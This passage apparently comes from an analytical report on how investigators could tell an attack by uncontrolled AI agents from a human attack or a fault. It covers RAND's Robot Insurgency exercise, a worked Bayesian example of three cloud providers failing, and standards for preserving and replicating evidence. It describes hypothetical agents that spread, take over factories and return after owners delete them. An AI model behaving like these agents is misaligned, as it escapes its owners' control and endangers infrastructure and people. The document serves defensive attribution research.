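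To test whether the agents react to events at other sites, investigators could remove them from a randomly chosen half of the affected sites and watch the other half. If the agents at the untouched sites repeatedly changed their behaviour right after a removal, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. However, owners would have to leave some intruders in place during the test.

#### The same findings from rival countries

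If American and Chinese investigators separately recovered the same agent from machines in their own countries, a forgery or a political motive would be much less plausible, because each government would normally want to blame the other.

Several official reports may rest on a single investigation. For example, an advisory on the Hugging Face incident from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, gives useful advice but relies on accounts by the companies involved, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened. Ideally, separate teams should collect their own evidence, use different tools and write down their conclusions before comparing them.

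### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Smith and colleagues at RAND studied what officials might do before they had evidence to distinguish AI control from a human attack or a fault. They ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. They counted 17 current or former government officials among the 50 participants, and most of the others were analysts. Each two-hour session had two turns.

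In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. A government could not easily prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation.

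Participants said the government lacked the means to analyse such an attack quickly. They wanted to be able to trace an agent's origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Private companies had much of the expertise, and the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. Participants also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI.

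They did find some "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. This is probably the most useful result of the exercise, because it means a government can start responding before it knows the cause.

The exercise is weaker evidence about how attribution would work, because the organisers announced the answer in the second turn and participants never had to judge whether the evidence was good enough. Attribution may also take longer than a week. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in, even though it had records of what they had done.

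### An invented case: three cloud providers fail

Suppose three large cloud providers stop working on the same morning. Investigators consider four explanations: a bad update or similar fault, a state attack carried out almost entirely by people, an AI-assisted attack by anyone, and AI control. For simplicity, the list leaves out an intrusion by AI agents that nobody authorised but that their owner could still stop.

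To compare two explanations, multiply their odds by how much more likely the new fact is under one than under the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the fact under A / chance of the fact under B)

The table shows the result after each fact, with the four probabilities rescaled to add up to 100%. All the numbers are illustrative.

| New fact | Bad update | State attack | AI-assisted attack | AI control |
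|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider is down | 95% | 3% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Two others fail within ten minutes | 65.5% | 20.7% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| All three had just installed the same update | 90.5% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| A chatbot claims responsibility | 90.5% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| The update contains a hidden backdoor | 1.9% | 58.9% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| Investigators recover agent records and a model | 0.1% | 2.9% | 92.1% | 4.8% |
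| *Ending A:* a person chose the targets, and the agents stop when police seize an account | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| *Ending B:* no human instructions turn up, and the agents adapt and return after arrests | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 15.9% | 83.6% |

The starting probability of an attack is low because faults cause most large cloud outages. The starting probability of AI control is one in a thousand, which is generous because no known outage has had that cause.

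The near-simultaneous failures make the investigators more suspicious of an attack. Separate faults would rarely coincide, while an attacker might strike all three providers together. Suppose the timing is ten times as likely under each of the other explanations as under a fault. Engineers then find that all three providers had installed the same update to a network component an hour earlier. Suppose this finding is five times as likely if a bad update caused the failures as under the other explanations. The shared update explains the timing, which had been the main reason to suspect an attack.

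The chatbot's statement changes nothing, because jokers and confused models could produce one whatever the cause.

On the second day, the component's maker finds that the update contains a backdoor that is not in the maker's own source code. A mistake is very unlikely to produce one, so this evidence favours deliberate action by 500 to 1. It does not help identify who acted, so a state attack is now the leading explanation only because it was the more likely kind of attack at the start.

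Four days later, investigators find a hijacked server that holds a working model and thousands of pages of agent records. The commands in the records match the model maker's own logs. Suppose this evidence is 50 times as likely with agents involved as without them. An AI-assisted attack then becomes the leading explanation by a wide margin, although a state could still have planted the files to mislead people.

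None of these facts has changed the odds between an AI-assisted attack and AI control, which are still 19 to 1. The speed of the attack or the skill of the agents would probably not change them much either. The important questions now are whether anyone is directing the agents and whether the owners can remove them.

In ending A, the records contain messages from a person who picked the three providers. When police seize that person's account, the agents stop. If this evidence is 100 times as likely under an AI-assisted attack as under the other explanations, investigators can clearly judge it to be an AI-assisted attack. If the account had belonged to an AI company running a test, and no one had instructed the agents to attack the providers, they would judge it to be an unauthorised AI intrusion.

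In ending B, investigators search the suspects' devices and accounts but find no instructions after the first one. After police arrest the suspects, the agents keep making new decisions, and copies keep returning for weeks after the providers delete them. If these findings are 100 times more likely under AI control than otherwise, AI control becomes the leading explanation, with a probability of about 84%.

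That figure depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially put the chance of AI control at 1 in 10,000 would end at only about 34%. The calculation also treats each fact as separate evidence, but one skilled forger could have planted the agents' records and removed the human messages. Even if the judgement is correct, it applies only to the systems that the investigators examined at three providers, not to most systems in every layer of computing.

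### A practical standard of proof

#### What to preserve

Responders should copy the memory and disks of affected machines before wiping them, and record a cryptographic hash of each copy so that others can detect later changes. They should give copies to at least two organisations that do not share computer systems. AI companies should keep the agents' transcripts, the model files and the account records, and internet providers should keep their own traffic counts.

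Owners will be under pressure to restart everything at once, because downtime costs a large company about $900,000 an hour, according to a Splunk estimate reported by Millward. A reasonable compromise is to preserve a random sample of the machines, along with any that look unusual, and restore the rest. Otherwise the evidence can disappear quickly. Unit 42 could not establish how many systems the hacker had attacked in one batch, because the hacker had deleted the list.

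#### What to publish

A public report should give a timeline, the fingerprints of malicious files, the network addresses involved and the records that support each main conclusion. It should also list the other explanations the investigators considered, the evidence against them and any records that were missing. Enterprise Security Tech noted that the lack of technical evidence was one of sceptics' main complaints about Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign.

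Some material should stay private. Publishing a working copy of a self-spreading agent would be reckless, and victims may have good reasons to remain anonymous. Investigators can share such material with a few outside laboratories, provided those laboratories are free to publish any disagreements with the investigators.

#### What others should repeat

A second laboratory should examine the preserved copies with different tools. It should also run the recovered agent on an isolated network, without instructions from a person, to see whether the agent can make the decisions the first team attributed to it. If it cannot, a person was probably helping it.

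Other teams should look for the same agent on machines that the first investigators never touched, preferably including some in a rival country. To support a claim of AI control, independent observers should also watch the owners try to remove the agent with software, physical disconnection, and clean replacement equipment. A claim of global compromise would need the same result from randomly chosen systems in every layer.

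Defenders should not wait for all of this evidence before acting. A hospital that finds an unknown agent on its network should disconnect the affected machines that day, even if the most likely explanation is a contractor's forgotten test. Disconnecting a few machines by mistake does little harm compared with blaming the wrong country for an attack, so assigning blame requires much better evidence.
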